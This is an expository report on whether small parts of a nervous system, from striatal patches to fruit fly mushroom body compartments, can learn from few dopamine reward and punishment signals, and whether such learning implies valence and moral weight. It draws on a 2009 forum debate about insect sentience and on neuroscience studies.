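# Whether a small part of a nervous system can learn and feel from few reward and punishment signals

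## The question and the terms it needs

Animals learn from reward and punishment. A rat that gets food after pressing a lever presses it more often, and one that gets a shock stops. Much of this learning happens at synapses, the junctions where one neuron (a nerve cell) passes signals to another. When something good or bad happens, small groups of neurons release chemicals such as dopamine, which change how strongly recently active synapses transmit signals. In a large brain these chemicals spread over many regions, so any small region receives only a small share. Whether such a region still changes and learns something of its own is a question for neuroscience. Showing that it learns would not settle whether it could also feel good or bad, or how much that would matter, which are questions for philosophy and ethics.

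### The 2009 exchange

The problem came up in an argument about insects. In *Sentience and brain size*, a thread on the utilitarian web forum Felicifia, Tomasik (2009) asked whether the capacity to suffer grows with the amount of nervous tissue. The answer mattered because, by his figures, about 10^18 insects were alive. Even with a one-in-ten chance that they feel anything, and feelings a thousandth as intense as ours, they would count morally as much as 10^14 humans.

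The next day, a participant called DanielLC proposed that pain is whatever makes an animal stop trying something, and pleasure is whatever makes it want to do more of it. He concluded that an animal that cannot learn feels neither. He added that without some test like this, nobody could say what an insect finds painful. Tomasik replied that insects do learn, but he doubted the criterion because reinforcement learning programs also adjust their behaviour to rewards, and he did not think they felt anything.

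They also disagreed about size. Tomasik suggested that a bigger body may simply need more tissue to deliver one basic message, that something hurts and the animal should act. DanielLC thought the extra tissue meant "telling the same message to more brain", with every part reacting in its own way. He compared the brain to a market, where bad news that reaches a million people causes about a million times as much pain as bad news that reaches one.

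Participants in the thread raised objections to the criterion. DanielLC noted that learned helplessness was a problem for his own view, because people who believe they have no control over their situation stop adjusting their behaviour yet still show other signs of distress. Tomasik suspected that evolution, not learning, makes hot objects hurt. DanielLC answered that a person who touches something hot avoids hot things afterwards, so the touch must have been bad. Such avoidance is a fair way to find out which events punish an animal, but it does not establish that the punishment consists in the learning, as the argument about small regions requires. Two days later, RyanCarey pointed out that pain and pleasure occur the first time an event happens, before anyone has learned from it.

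David Pearce, a utilitarian philosopher, pointed out that electrodes in certain tiny areas of the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion, can produce agony or delight, while stimulating large parts of the brain does very little. Perhaps, then, only those small areas have the feeling, and the rest of the brain just receives signals about it. DanielLC replied that if only the limbic system felt happiness, only the limbic system would learn, which is plainly false. This reply assumes that whatever learns from reward also feels it.

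In July DanielLC wrote that if consciousness is all-or-nothing and insects have it, it seems at least as likely that every tiny piece of a human brain has it. Tomasik objected that opening a text file takes many subroutines, none of which opens the file by itself. DanielLC thought brains were less like that, since a person who loses half a brain is still a person. He thought one could probably cut out a tiny piece of brain and still condition it, and he asked whether anyone knew of research on this. He strongly suspected that some pieces would pass such a test and doubted that all would. Tomasik knew of no such study, but he offered the case of Nico, a patient who had lost one hemisphere and whose skills in mathematics, art and music had apparently migrated to the other. DanielLC took this as proof that the remaining tissue could learn, but he still wanted to see somebody condition a piece.

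His wording doesn't distinguish between classical and instrumental conditioning. Classical conditioning is learning that one event predicts another, as when a dog salivates at a sound that has come before food. Instrumental conditioning, which many of the sources call operant conditioning, is learning from the consequences of one's own responses. DanielLC's July posts mention classical conditioning, although in May he had explained that he meant operant conditioning. Only instrumental conditioning fits a criterion about repeating and avoiding acts.

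Researchers had by then conditioned pieces of nervous system, some very small. In *Operant Reward Learning in Aplysia*, Brembs, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2002) gave dopamine to a single neuron of the sea slug *Aplysia* depending on its activity, and found changes like those that follow training the whole animal. Stein, Xue and Belluzzi had tried something similar in *A cellular analogue of operant conditioning*, using single cells in slices of hippocampus, a brain region important for memory.

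The experiment closest to what DanielLC described came later. Costa, Baxter and Byrne (2022), in *Neuronal population activity dynamics reveal a low-dimensional signature of operant learning*, removed the buccal ganglia of *Aplysia*, the clusters of neurons that drive feeding, and pinned them in artificial seawater. The isolated ganglia still produce the bursts of nerve activity that would make an intact slug grasp and swallow food. Whenever a burst resembled swallowing, the experimenters stimulated a dopamine-rich nerve that normally carries the rewarding effect of seaweed. Each trained preparation had a yoked control, a second set of ganglia that received the same stimulation regardless of its own activity. The rate of swallowing-like bursts rose by a median of 0.27 per minute in the trained ganglia and 0.10 in the controls. Other bursts showed no such difference.

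With seven pairs of preparations and a p-value of 0.03, this result is not overwhelming on its own, but it agrees with earlier work on the same circuit. So an isolated piece of nervous system in a dish can learn from the consequences of what it does. However, this piece was a complete feeding circuit with its own reward nerve attached, and a random cube of human cortex has nothing comparable.

### The argument in steps

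The thread's most direct statement about small regions is a comment by Carl Shulman, which Tomasik posted in August 2013. Shulman was responding to a comparison between a man and a snail that receive equally many pain messages. He wrote that each smaller subregion gets only a small number of positive and negative reinforcement signals, scaled down with its size, other things equal, but that these are still enough to drastically change the strength of its synapses for whatever it is learning. DanielLC had asked that spring whether a human might count as sentient many times over. Tomasik later allowed, in the essay *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?* on his website Reducing Suffering, that large brains could contain parts isolated enough to resemble small brains.

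In this report, a subsystem is any part of a nervous system that can be distinguished by anatomy or function, from one cell to a hemisphere. A reinforcement signal indicates that something good or bad has happened and changes how a circuit responds later.

1. Small subsystems receive reinforcement signals. Dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions, tests this, and so do the few neurons that serve each memory compartment of a fruit fly.
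2. The signals change the subsystem's synapses. The striatum and the fly bear on this as well, along with single cells and, for signals that come rarely, mice that learn from few rewards.
3. The changes amount to learning by the subsystem. The evidence comes from spinal cords cut off from the brain, neurons grown in a dish and octopus arms.
4. Learning from reward and punishment brings valence. People who learn without reporting any experience are a test of this, as are animals that seem to feel without dopamine. Separated hemispheres and the claim that a human brain contains many smaller minds belong here too.
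5. Valence matters morally. Here the dispute is over how much, and in particular whether pain counts for more when it changes more synapses.

Experiments can, in principle, settle the first three steps. Learning by a subsystem requires some output that an observer can score, and DanielLC noticed that the score can depend on how the observer reads the output. Suppose a program usually prints numbers around 2, prints −1 once, and from then on prints numbers around 1. It seems to have moved towards the −1, as if rewarded for it. But if the same bits are read as unsigned numbers, the −1 becomes 4,294,967,295, and the program has moved away from it. With a slug's feeding ganglia, the muscles show how to read the output, because one pattern makes the slug swallow food and another makes it spit the food out. A slab of cortex has no muscles, so experimenters would have to choose how to read its output.

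The fourth step is philosophical as well as empirical. Experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, means that there is something it is like to be in a state, such as having a toothache. Presumably there is nothing it is like to be a thermostat. Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience, so a subsystem without experience has no valence, however well it learns. Another participant in the thread, Darklight, objected that learning does not require awareness, and cited H. M., a patient who could no longer form conscious long-term memories after brain surgery but still acquired motor skills. H. M. was awake and feeling things while he practised, and lacked only the later recollection, so the objection is weaker than it looks. But his case does show that someone can learn something without knowing about it, and a person can accept the first three steps without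 accepting the fourth and not contradict themselves.

A weaker version of the fourth step is easier to defend. It treats learning from reward as some evidence of valence, to be weighed with other evidence. On this version, conditioning a small piece of tissue makes it more likely that the tissue feels something, but people will dispute how much more likely. Even a subsystem that certainly felt something might have very little moral weight, which is how much a being's welfare counts compared with another's.

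### How a reinforcement signal changes a synapse

The second step rests on a fairly well-supported theory. Synaptic plasticity is a lasting change in a synapse, the connection between two neurons. Under the older Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse changes when the neurons on either side of it are active together. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, use the example of a rat in a T-shaped maze to show that this rule does not take reward into account. Cells that represent the junction fire together with cells that represent turning left, and the rule strengthens the link between them whether or not there is cheese on the left.

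A third factor supplies the information about the cheese. Usually it is a neuromodulator, a chemical such as dopamine, serotonin, acetylcholine or noradrenaline that adjusts how neurons respond and how their synapses change. The three-factor rule, in a simplified form, is

Δw = η × e × M

Here Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, or weight. The learning rate η is a constant that sets the size of the changes. The eligibility trace e is a short-lived mark that joint activity leaves at the synapse, and M is the reinforcement signal that arrives there. If M is zero, the mark fades and the weight stays the same. A negative M, for an outcome worse than expected, weakens a synapse that a positive M would have strengthened.

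Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, write the rule in continuous time. The weight changes at the rate e × M. The trace grows with joint activity, at a rate set by η, and decays with a time constant τ. For a single brief signal, the short form gives the same result.

The trace has to last for about the right time. Gerstner and colleagues imagine a baby who grasps for a bottle and succeeds on the third try. A trace much shorter than a second would be gone before the milk arrived, and a much longer one would strengthen the two failed attempts nearly as much as the successful one. Theorists therefore expected the trace to last between 0.2 and 2 seconds for simple actions, but until about 2015 they had almost no measurements to test this.

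The clearest test that Gerstner and colleagues review, by Yagishita and others in 2014, used neurons from the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. The experimenters released glutamate, the usual excitatory transmitter, at single spines (the tiny bumps on which synapses sit), made the receiving neuron fire straight afterwards, and repeated this pairing ten times within a second. They stimulated the dopamine fibres at different times before, during or after the pairings. The spines grew if dopamine came during the pairings or up to about a second after them. Dopamine two seconds before or four seconds after had no effect.

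The delay a synapse can tolerate varies between tissues. In slices of cortex, noradrenaline still worked after five seconds, and in the hippocampus, dopamine worked after as much as a minute. *Postsynaptic burst reactivation of hippocampal neurons enables associative plasticity* extends the hippocampal delay to ten minutes, provided that the receiving neuron fires again in bursts while dopamine is present. According to *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, some hippocampal learning fits the rule less well than it fits a two-factor rule, in which activity in the sending neuron alone leaves the trace.

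For small subsystems, M is the important term in the formula. Gerstner and colleagues give it no neuron index, because the fibres that release neuromodulators branch widely and many synapses share one signal. Theorists sometimes call such a signal global, though it does not reach every region or every synapse. The robotics paper *Synaptic motor adaptation* (2023) uses a regional M, with a separate value for each receiving neuron. This is the safer way to read the formula, because a synapse can respond only to the dopamine that reaches it.

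### Three meanings of "few signals"

The formula does not include the size of the region containing the synapse. Shulman's remark that a small region gets few signals can therefore mean different things, with very different consequences.

"Few signals" may mean a low total signal, which is all the reinforcement activity that reaches the subsystem, summed over its synapses. It may also mean a low signal density, which is the strength of the signal at each synapse, or a low event rate, which means that signals seldom arrive. The numbers below are invented for illustration. They assume a learning rate of 0.1, a trace of 0.5 at every synapse each time a signal arrives, and changes that add together.

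| Region | Synapses | M at each synapse | Signals per hour | Total per signal | Change at each synapse after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000,000 | 1 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 |
| Small | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Large, thin signal | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |
| Small, rare signal | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.05 |

The small region receives a thousandth as much signal as the large one, but each of its synapses changes by the same amount. A low total doesn't reduce the change at each synapse if the total is low only because the region has fewer synapses. If the same total of 1,000 were spread over a million synapses, each would change a thousandth as much. When signals are rare, each one still has its full effect, but learning takes longer unless the animal learns more from each event.

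The traces largely determine which synapses change. Frémaux and Gerstner describe a network that has learned to recognize apples and is then shown a banana for the first time. The novelty signal reaches both the apple and the banana synapses, but only the banana synapses change, because only their neurons were active together. Similarly, a small region can receive plenty of dopamine and learn nothing from it if it took no part in the activity that earned the reward.

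Equal change at each synapse also doesn't mean equal learning. A thousand synapses can presumably store much less than a million, and some features of learning may need many cells. When Stein and Belluzzi reinforced single neurons, the schedule of reinforcement made no difference and relearning was no faster than initial learning. Both matter in behaving animals, where the schedule affects learning and relearning is faster, so they suggested that these effects may be properties of systems of neurons.

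On the total-signal reading, Shulman's claim about synapses holds if M stays the same as regions get smaller. The formula cannot guarantee that M stays the same. That depends on how densely the dopamine fibres branch, how far dopamine spreads after release, and how much of it a synapse needs.

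## How a dopamine signal reaches a small part of the striatum

Dopamine fibres supply the striatum more densely than any other part of the brain, making it a good place to check whether M stays the same as regions get smaller. The striatum lies beneath the cortex, which provides most of its input, and it influences the cortex in turn through a chain of other deep structures. *Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum* (2026) lists decision making, learning, motor control and habit formation among the behaviours the striatum contributes to.

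The striatum's main cells are medium spiny neurons. Each has thousands of spines, and most spines receive a fibre from the cortex or the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. Dopamine can strengthen or weaken the synapses where these fibres meet the spines.

The dopamine comes from two neighbouring groups of cells in the midbrain, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area. According to *Dysregulation of Midbrain Dopamine System and the Pathophysiology of Schizophrenia*, in rodents the cells nearest the midline supply the nucleus accumbens and other reward-related parts at the bottom of the striatum. Cells further to the side supply the upper parts, which are involved in habits and movement.

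### Reward prediction error

Dopamine neurons respond to rewards, but how strongly they respond depends on what the animal expected. On the standard account they signal a reward prediction error, which is the outcome minus the expectation:

δ = r − V

Here r is the reward the animal gets and V is the reward it expected. After each trial, V changes by α × δ, where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, so the expectation moves part of the way towards the outcome.

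Suppose a rat hears a tone and then gets a food pellet. The pellet counts as 1, α is 0.5, and the rat starts with no expectation. On the third trial, the experimenter withholds the food.

| Trial | Expected (V) | Received (r) | Error (δ) | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.375 |

The second pellet is identical to the first but produces half the error because the rat partly expects it. On the third trial, no pellet follows the tone, and the error is large and negative because the rat expected one.

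Dopamine neurons carry these errors as changes in their firing. *Decoding the Dopamine Signal in Macaque Prefrontal Cortex*, a simulation study, puts their resting rate at about 5 impulses per second. An unexpected reward raises the rate to between 15 and 26, and the omission of a reward stops the firing. Cues that predict reward can also set off bursts (*Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling*, 2025), so after enough training the tone produces a burst too. In the three-factor rule, δ takes the place of M, but this doesn't establish whether a burst of dopamine also feels pleasant.

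The prediction error is the difference between what happened to the whole rat and what the whole rat expected. The dopamine that reaches a patch of striatum therefore depends on how the rat is doing, regardless of what the patch contributed. The patch can still learn something different from its neighbours because it has its own eligibility traces, but it doesn't set the standard for whether an outcome is good or bad.

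### How much of the striatum one axon covers

It is hard to see how far a single dopamine neuron's signal spreads, because thousands of axons run through the same tissue. To trace single neurons, Matsuda, Furuta and colleagues used a virus that makes infected cells produce a green fluorescent protein in their membranes (*Single Nigrostriatal Dopaminergic Neurons Form Widely Spread and Highly Dense Axonal Arborizations*, 2009). They injected so little of it into the midbrains of 42 rats that only a few cells lit up in many of the rats. Of the 70 labelled cells they examined, 21 made dopamine. The axons of 13 of these were tangled with others, leaving eight that the researchers could trace from end to end.

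The eight axons averaged 47 centimetres in length, and the longest measured 78 centimetres, all within a striatum of about 20 cubic millimetres. An older labelling method had found an average of less than 4 centimetres, so earlier researchers had apparently missed most of each axon. Each axon's branches spread through between 0.45% and 5.7% of the striatum on its side of the brain. The mean was 2.7%, a volume that contains about 75,000 striatal neurons.

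These bushes overlap heavily. Matsuda and colleagues assumed that the substantia nigra has 3,500 to 7,200 dopamine neurons on each side, and calculated that an average striatal neuron lies within the bushes of 95 to 194 of them. Some anatomists use a higher count of 12,000, which would raise the result to about 330. The calculation is approximate because the researchers outlined each bush and assumed that the axon influenced every neuron inside, without counting contacts. It also relies on a small sample of eight cells, chosen partly because their axons happened to lie apart from others.

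Even so, we can use the figures to answer much of the question that Shulman's remark raised. A cube of rat striatum 0.1 millimetres wide would hold about 140 neurons. If dopamine axons are spread evenly, their average length multiplied by the number of dopamine neurons implies 8 to 17 centimetres of axon inside that cube. The cube has a tiny share of the total signal, but as much axon per neuron as the whole striatum. So within one striatum, a smaller region has less total signal but roughly the same signal density.

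### Whether dopamine keeps pace with brain size

Comparing a small brain with a large one is harder than comparing parts of the same brain. *Dopamine modulation of learning and memory in the prefrontal cortex* gives totals for the midbrain dopamine neurons on both sides: 20,000 to 30,000 in mice, 40,000 to 45,000 in rats, 160,000 to 320,000 in monkeys and 400,000 to 600,000 in young humans. The striatum grows much faster than this. Bolam and Pissadaki (2012), in *Living on the edge with too many mouths to feed*, compared the rat with the human:

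| One side of the brain | Rat | Human | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra | 12,000 | 382,000 | 32-fold |
| Volume of striatum (mm³) | 19.9 | 6,280 | 316-fold |
| Striatum per dopamine neuron (mm³) | 0.0017 | 0.0164 | 10-fold |
| Estimated striatal synapses per dopamine neuron | 102,000–245,000 | 1.0–2.4 million | 10-fold |

The two sources disagree on the human count. One gives 382,000 dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra on one side, or about 764,000 on both sides. The other gives an upper figure of 600,000 for the substantia nigra and ventral tegmental area combined. On the lower counts, each human dopamine neuron would have to serve 20 to 35 times as much striatum as a rat's. On either source's count, the number of neurons clearly increases less from rat to human than the size of the striatum does.

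Whether the signal keeps pace depends on the size of the axons. The last row of the table can't be used to check this, because Bolam and Pissadaki assumed that dopamine fibres are as dense in the human striatum as in the rat's and calculated that each neuron would then need about 4.5 metres of axon. They proposed that such a large axon leaves the cell with little energy to spare, and that this helps to explain why these neurons die in Parkinson's disease. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but at the time all the detailed measurements of these axons came from rats. If human axons were no longer than rat axons, dopamine fibres would be a tenth as dense in the human striatum as in the rat's.

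*Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees* (2026) cites evidence that genes for making dopamine are more active in the human striatum than in the chimpanzee or macaque striatum. It also cites evidence that the human striatum has more interneurons (neurons with only local connections) containing a dopamine-making enzyme than the striatum of other African apes.

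A reduced dopamine supply might do less harm than it seems. Most people with Parkinson's disease have lost over 70% of the dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra before their movement symptoms appear, which Matsuda and colleagues connect with the heavy overlap between axons. Surviving axons also sprout new branches, so M probably falls by a smaller proportion than the number of neurons. But this evidence concerns movement, which may tolerate a loss that would already impair learning.

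If the density does stay the same, each axon in a large brain would also cover a smaller share of the striatum. An average rat axon covers 2.7% of the striatum on its side of the brain. A human axon with ten times the volume would cover about 0.09%, which would make it easier for different parts of the striatum to receive different signals.

### From the release site to the synapse

Dopamine leaves an axon only at certain points, so an axon that passes near a small part of the striatum may not deliver dopamine to it. The axon has swellings called varicosities, which are full of vesicles, small packets of dopamine. Only about a quarter to a third of varicosities have the proteins that let a nerve impulse empty a vesicle quickly. *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission*, a 2024 review, reports that removing one of these proteins, called RIM, from dopamine neurons disrupts the release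 that impulses normally cause. In varicosities that have these proteins, an impulse is very likely to release dopamine and does so within milliseconds.

Dopamine axons in the mouse striatum have a working release site about every 4 micrometres. Because so many axons overlap, there is roughly one site for every 25 cubic micrometres of tissue, and most synapses lie within a few micrometres of one. But in the rat data that Bolam and Pissadaki used, only about one in fifteen of the spines with input from the cortex or thalamus also had a synapse with a dopamine fibre. The other spines depend on dopamine that diffuses to them.

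Dopamine thins out quickly as it spreads. About three milliseconds after a vesicle empties, the concentration has fallen below 200 nanomolar, while most receptors seem to need about 1,000 to activate. A single vesicle therefore probably activates only receptors less than a micrometre away. When dopamine neurons fire at their resting rate and out of sync, much of the striatum lies outside these small zones.

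After an unexpected reward, many axons release dopamine at once. Their dopamine clouds merge, and transporters can't carry the dopamine back into the axons fast enough to clear it. A long burst from one neuron raises dopamine much less, because most of the release comes with the first few impulses and the release sites then need tens of seconds to recover. This slow recovery is one reason the spacing of rewards might matter. A synapse gets a strong signal when many of the axons around it fire together, and the overlap between axons found in the tracing study makes this possible even in a very small patch.

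Other regions have far fewer release sites. *Decoding the Dopamine Signal in Macaque Prefrontal Cortex* uses measurements from one layer of monkey cortex that work out at about one site per 5,000 cubic micrometres, with an average of 9 micrometres from each site to the next. That is 200 times sparser than the figure for mouse striatum, though the monkey figure is a count of vesicle clusters and the mouse figure is a count of sites with release machinery. The reassuring result for a small cube of striatum therefore doesn't carry over to a small cube of cortex, and DanielLC's "tiny piece" of brain could be from either region.

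### What dopamine does to a single spine

In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity*, Yagishita, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2014) tested whether reinforcement can change individual spines. Gerstner and colleagues reviewed this study, and Yagishita's doctoral thesis of the same title describes the procedure in detail.

The researchers used light to control the two chemicals separately. They put a light-sensitive channel into the dopamine neurons of mice, so that blue light made the neurons' fibres release dopamine in a brain slice, and they freed glutamate with a finely focused laser. They paired each pulse of glutamate with three impulses in the receiving neuron, ten milliseconds later. They repeated the one-second series of pairings fifteen times, at ten-second intervals. To release dopamine, they used ten flashes of light, lasting a third of a second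 in all, at a fixed delay from the start of the pairings.

Spines grew most when dopamine came 0.6 seconds after the start. The published window runs from 0.3 to 2 seconds, but in the thesis, growth differed significantly from pairing without dopamine only at delays of 0.6 and 1 second. Larger spines also passed on stronger signals. When the researchers stimulated incoming fibres with an electrode instead of releasing glutamate with a laser, the synapses strengthened at a delay of 0.6 seconds but not at 0 or 2. In *A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning*, a separate group, Shindou, Shindou and colleagues, looked for an eligibility trace in recordings from striatal neurons of adult mice.

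Spines within 3 micrometres of the stimulated one did not grow, although the light released dopamine throughout the slice. Dopamine and the neuron's own impulses together activated an enzyme, protein kinase A, in both the stimulated spine and its neighbours. But CaMKII, a second enzyme that growth requires, became strongly active only in the spine that had received glutamate. Many spines therefore received the dopamine signal, and glutamate determined which of them grew in response.

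The smallest unit that reinforcement can change is therefore a single spine, about a micrometre across. This strongly supports the second step of the argument, that reinforcement signals change a subsystem's synapses, at least in cells like those tested, which carry the D1 type of dopamine receptor. About half of medium spiny neurons mainly carry the D2 type, which has largely opposite effects inside the cell. Every spine in the slice got the dopamine, so the experiment doesn't show that a dopamine signal can reach one spine alone. It also doesn't show that a subsystem can learn, because one enlarged spine barely changes what its neuron does.

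### One broadcast or many local signals

Anatomy suggests that a small region of the striatum receives nearly the same dopamine signal as its close neighbours. If the branches of each rat dopamine axon filled a ball of average volume, about a millimetre across, two points a tenth of a millimetre apart would share about 85% of their dopamine axons, and two points more than a millimetre apart would share none. Real axons branch irregularly, so these figures only indicate the rough scale. A patch of a few hundred neurons can hardly have dopamine neurons of its own, unlike a memory compartment in a fruit fly, which a few cells supply.

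Even the two tissue types of the striatum receive dopamine signals from the same axons. Patches called striosomes, which make up 10–13% of the rat striatum, sit within a larger matrix and have different connections. All eight axons that Matsuda and colleagues traced entered both tissues, though one had 43% of its length in striosomes and another only 4%.

The ventral tegmental area can probably signal to smaller regions than the substantia nigra can. Bolam and Pissadaki estimated that each of its neurons makes 12,000 to 30,000 synapses in the rat, about an eighth as many as a neuron in the substantia nigra. *Increased vulnerability of nigral dopamine neurons after expansion of their axonal arborization* (2019) found a difference in the same direction in mice, after labelling several hundred cells in one area or the other.

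Different dopamine neurons also carry different signals. *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons* (Engelhard et al., 2019) reports recordings from more than 300 of these neurons in mice running through a virtual maze. Groups of neurons responded to different variables, such as the animal's position, its movements or its past accuracy, and neighbouring neurons tended to belong to the same group. Responses to the reward itself were much more widely shared. Because neighbouring dopamine neurons tend to send their axons to similar places, different parts of the striatum probably receive different mixtures of these signals.

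Rewards don't affect every neuron in the same way either. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, analysed recordings from mice that received unpredictable amounts of a drink. The amount at which a neuron switched from a pause to a burst varied from cell to cell, so a middling drink was better than expected for some and worse than expected for others. If all the neurons used one expectation, they would switch at the same amount. The researchers argued that the population represents a range of possible rewards, whereas the formula above has only an average. If one patch of striatum received more axons than another from the cells that switched at larger amounts, the same drink could weaken synapses in the first patch and strengthen them in the second. However, recordings from cell bodies can't show whether the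 axons are sorted in this way.

Bulumulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most recent challenge to the idea of a uniform broadcast by studying where dopamine lands. In *Synapse-like specializations at dopamine release sites orchestrate efficient and precise neuromodulatory signaling*, they grew dopamine neurons together with cortical or striatal neurons on a film that glows when dopamine touches it. On average, 34% of the varicosities in view released dopamine. These lay against the cell bodies or branches of other neurons, while varicosities that touched only glia, the supporting cells of the brain, released none. The axons were also more often close to cells with dopamine receptors. In cultures with cortical neurons, 97% of the area of nuclei from cells making the D1 receptor lay within 2 micrometres of a dopamine axon, compared with 56% for nuclei in general.

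Neurons in culture form contacts readily, so these percentages may not hold in a living brain. But Bulumulla and colleagues also found that clusters of receptors tended to sit near dopamine varicosities in intact tissue from the striatum, amygdala and prefrontal cortex of mice. If release is as targeted as this suggests, a sparse supply of dopamine could have more effect than the average spacing between release sites implies, which would matter most in the cortex. Targeted release still doesn't give each cell a separate signal, because all the sites on an axon depend on the same impulses.

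The midbrain may not fully control the signal. Interneurons in the striatum that release acetylcholine can trigger dopamine release from nearby axons, so in principle a patch could influence its own M. Much of the evidence comes from artificial stimulation, and it is uncertain how often this happens while an animal learns.

Dopamine signals about reward are therefore roughly uniform over a few tenths of a millimetre, but not across the striatum as a whole. A tiny patch shares its reinforcement signal with tens of thousands of neighbouring neurons. A larger territory is more likely to have a signal of its own.

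### Noise in a very small region

A small region that receives the same average density of dopamine signals as a large one still has one disadvantage. Dopamine release is partly random, and the random variations cancel out less when there are fewer release sites.

Suppose that a reward causes an average of k independent release events in a region, and that each event adds the same amount of dopamine. If the number of events varies at random, it typically differs from k by about √k, which is a relative error of 1/√k. Averaging over n rewards reduces this error to 1/√(kn). The table uses the densities of release sites given earlier and assumes one event per site for each reward.

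| Region | k | Error for one reward | Error averaged over 25 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube of mouse striatum, 100 micrometres a side | 40,000 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Cube of mouse striatum, 10 micrometres a side | 40 | 16% | 3% |
| Cube of monkey prefrontal cortex, 100 micrometres a side | 200 | 7% | 1.4% |

The smaller striatal cube is about the size of one cell body, and the dopamine signal would be usable even there. A cube of the same size in the monkey cortex would usually contain no release site, so it would depend entirely on dopamine released outside it.

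Assuming independence underestimates these errors for larger regions, because the release sites along an axon receive the same impulses. If each of the 95 to 194 axons that reach a point in the rat striatum varied independently, their firing alone would add an error of 7–10%, however many release sites the patch contained. Dopamine neurons also share inputs and have electrical connections with one another. Averaging over more axons in a larger region would not reduce any error common to all these neurons.

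Detecting a pause depends even more on the number of neurons than detecting a burst does. If a neuron that averages five impulses a second fired at random, it would be silent during any given fifth of a second about 37% of the time, so its silence would be weak evidence of a missing reward. A hundred neurons falling silent together would be a clear signal, and about that many axons run through a small patch of striatum.

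Repeated rewards average out the independent part of the noise only if each reward changes the synapses slightly, so that errors in opposite directions can cancel. A region that learned a lot from one reward would also store the error in that reward's signal. A small region can therefore learn about as reliably as a large one if it learns slowly from many rewards, but learning is harder for it when rewards are few.

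## Fruit fly memory compartments taught by a few neurons

In the fruit fly *Drosophila*, some of the regions that store memories have dopamine neurons that supply no other region, in a few cases just one on each side of the brain. A small patch of rat striatum, by contrast, gets its dopamine from a hundred or more neurons, which also supply the tissue around it. Researchers can switch on these dopamine neurons in the fly with light, so they can send a reinforcement signal to one small region but not its neighbours and see what changes.

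### The mushroom body and its compartments

These regions are parts of the mushroom body, a structure on each side of an insect's brain that stores memories. In flies, these are mainly memories of smells. Aso, Hattori and colleagues (2014), in *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body provides a logic*, mapped its cells by searching 7,000 strains of fly, each with a different set of labelled neurons.

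About 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain code odours. Each has about six inputs, drawn roughly at random from the fly's 50 or so odour channels, and any one odour activates only a small share of the cells. Their axons run side by side into the lobes of the mushroom body, where they connect to the output neurons that carry signals to the rest of the brain. *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection* reports only 34 output neurons on each side, of 21 types. When active, some draw the fly towards an odour and others drive it away.

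Dopamine neurons also send axons into the lobes, and Aso and colleagues found 20 types of them. Their branches line up with those of the output neurons and divide the lobes into 15 compartments. Each type serves only one or two compartments. A Kenyon cell passes through several compartments and makes separate synapses in each, so a fly can store several memories of the same odour in different places.

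The number of dopamine neurons varies a lot between compartments. Compartment γ5 (the letter stands for the lobe and the number for the position along it) has 8 to 21 on each side of the brain. Five types of dopamine neuron in a cluster called PPL1 have one cell per side, and the type that serves γ1pedc, which is γ1 plus a short stretch of the stalk behind it, has one or two. PPL1 cells branch into the mushroom bodies on both sides, so a compartment such as α3 gets its main dopamine supply from two cells, although up to about 1,000 Kenyon cells run through it.

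Researchers have since built connectomes, wiring diagrams reconstructed from electron microscope images, that match this layout. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* lists 22 types of output neuron and about 20 types of dopamine neuron. The extra output type is presumably a neuron outside the lobes that Aso and colleagues had listed separately. In this connectome, about 8% of Kenyon cells receive mostly visual input.

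Averaging the signals of only two dopamine neurons removes little noise. A compartment with two dopamine neurons would have an error of about 70% for one event, on the same rough assumption that gave an error of 7–10% for a point in the rat striatum. Averaging over a dozen shocks in a training session would reduce the error to about 20%.

### One lesson, step by step

In a standard experiment, a fly smells one odour while it gets electric shocks and then a second odour without shocks. Later it chooses between them. *Pairing-Dependent Plasticity in a Dissected Fly Brain Is Input-Specific* summarises the usual account of how the fly learns. Applied to γ1pedc, it goes like this:

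1. The first odour activates a small group of Kenyon cells, whose axons carry the same pattern into all the compartments they pass through.
2. The shocks activate dopamine neurons of the PPL1 cluster, including those that serve γ1pedc.
3. Dopamine spreads through the compartment, but only the synapses of Kenyon cells that the odour activated become weaker.
4. The compartment's output neuron, which attracts flies when it is active, now responds less to the first odour.
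5. When the fly smells that odour again, the pull towards it is weaker than the push away from it, and the fly avoids it.

Dopamine weakens the active synapses here, whereas it strengthened them in the striatal spines described in the previous section. In this account, the output neuron's own activity plays no role, so the learning rule is closer to the two-factor rule proposed for parts of the hippocampus than to the three-factor rule.

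Rewards cause the same kind of change in other compartments. Sugar activates a different cluster of dopamine neurons, called PAM, which weakens synapses onto output neurons that drive flies away. Researchers were slow to discover this because they believed that dopamine signalled punishment and that octopamine, an insect relative of noradrenaline, signalled reward. The review *Shocking Revelations and Saccharin Sweetness in the Study of Drosophila Olfactory Memory* attributes this ten-year mistake to a genetic tool that missed many dopamine neurons.

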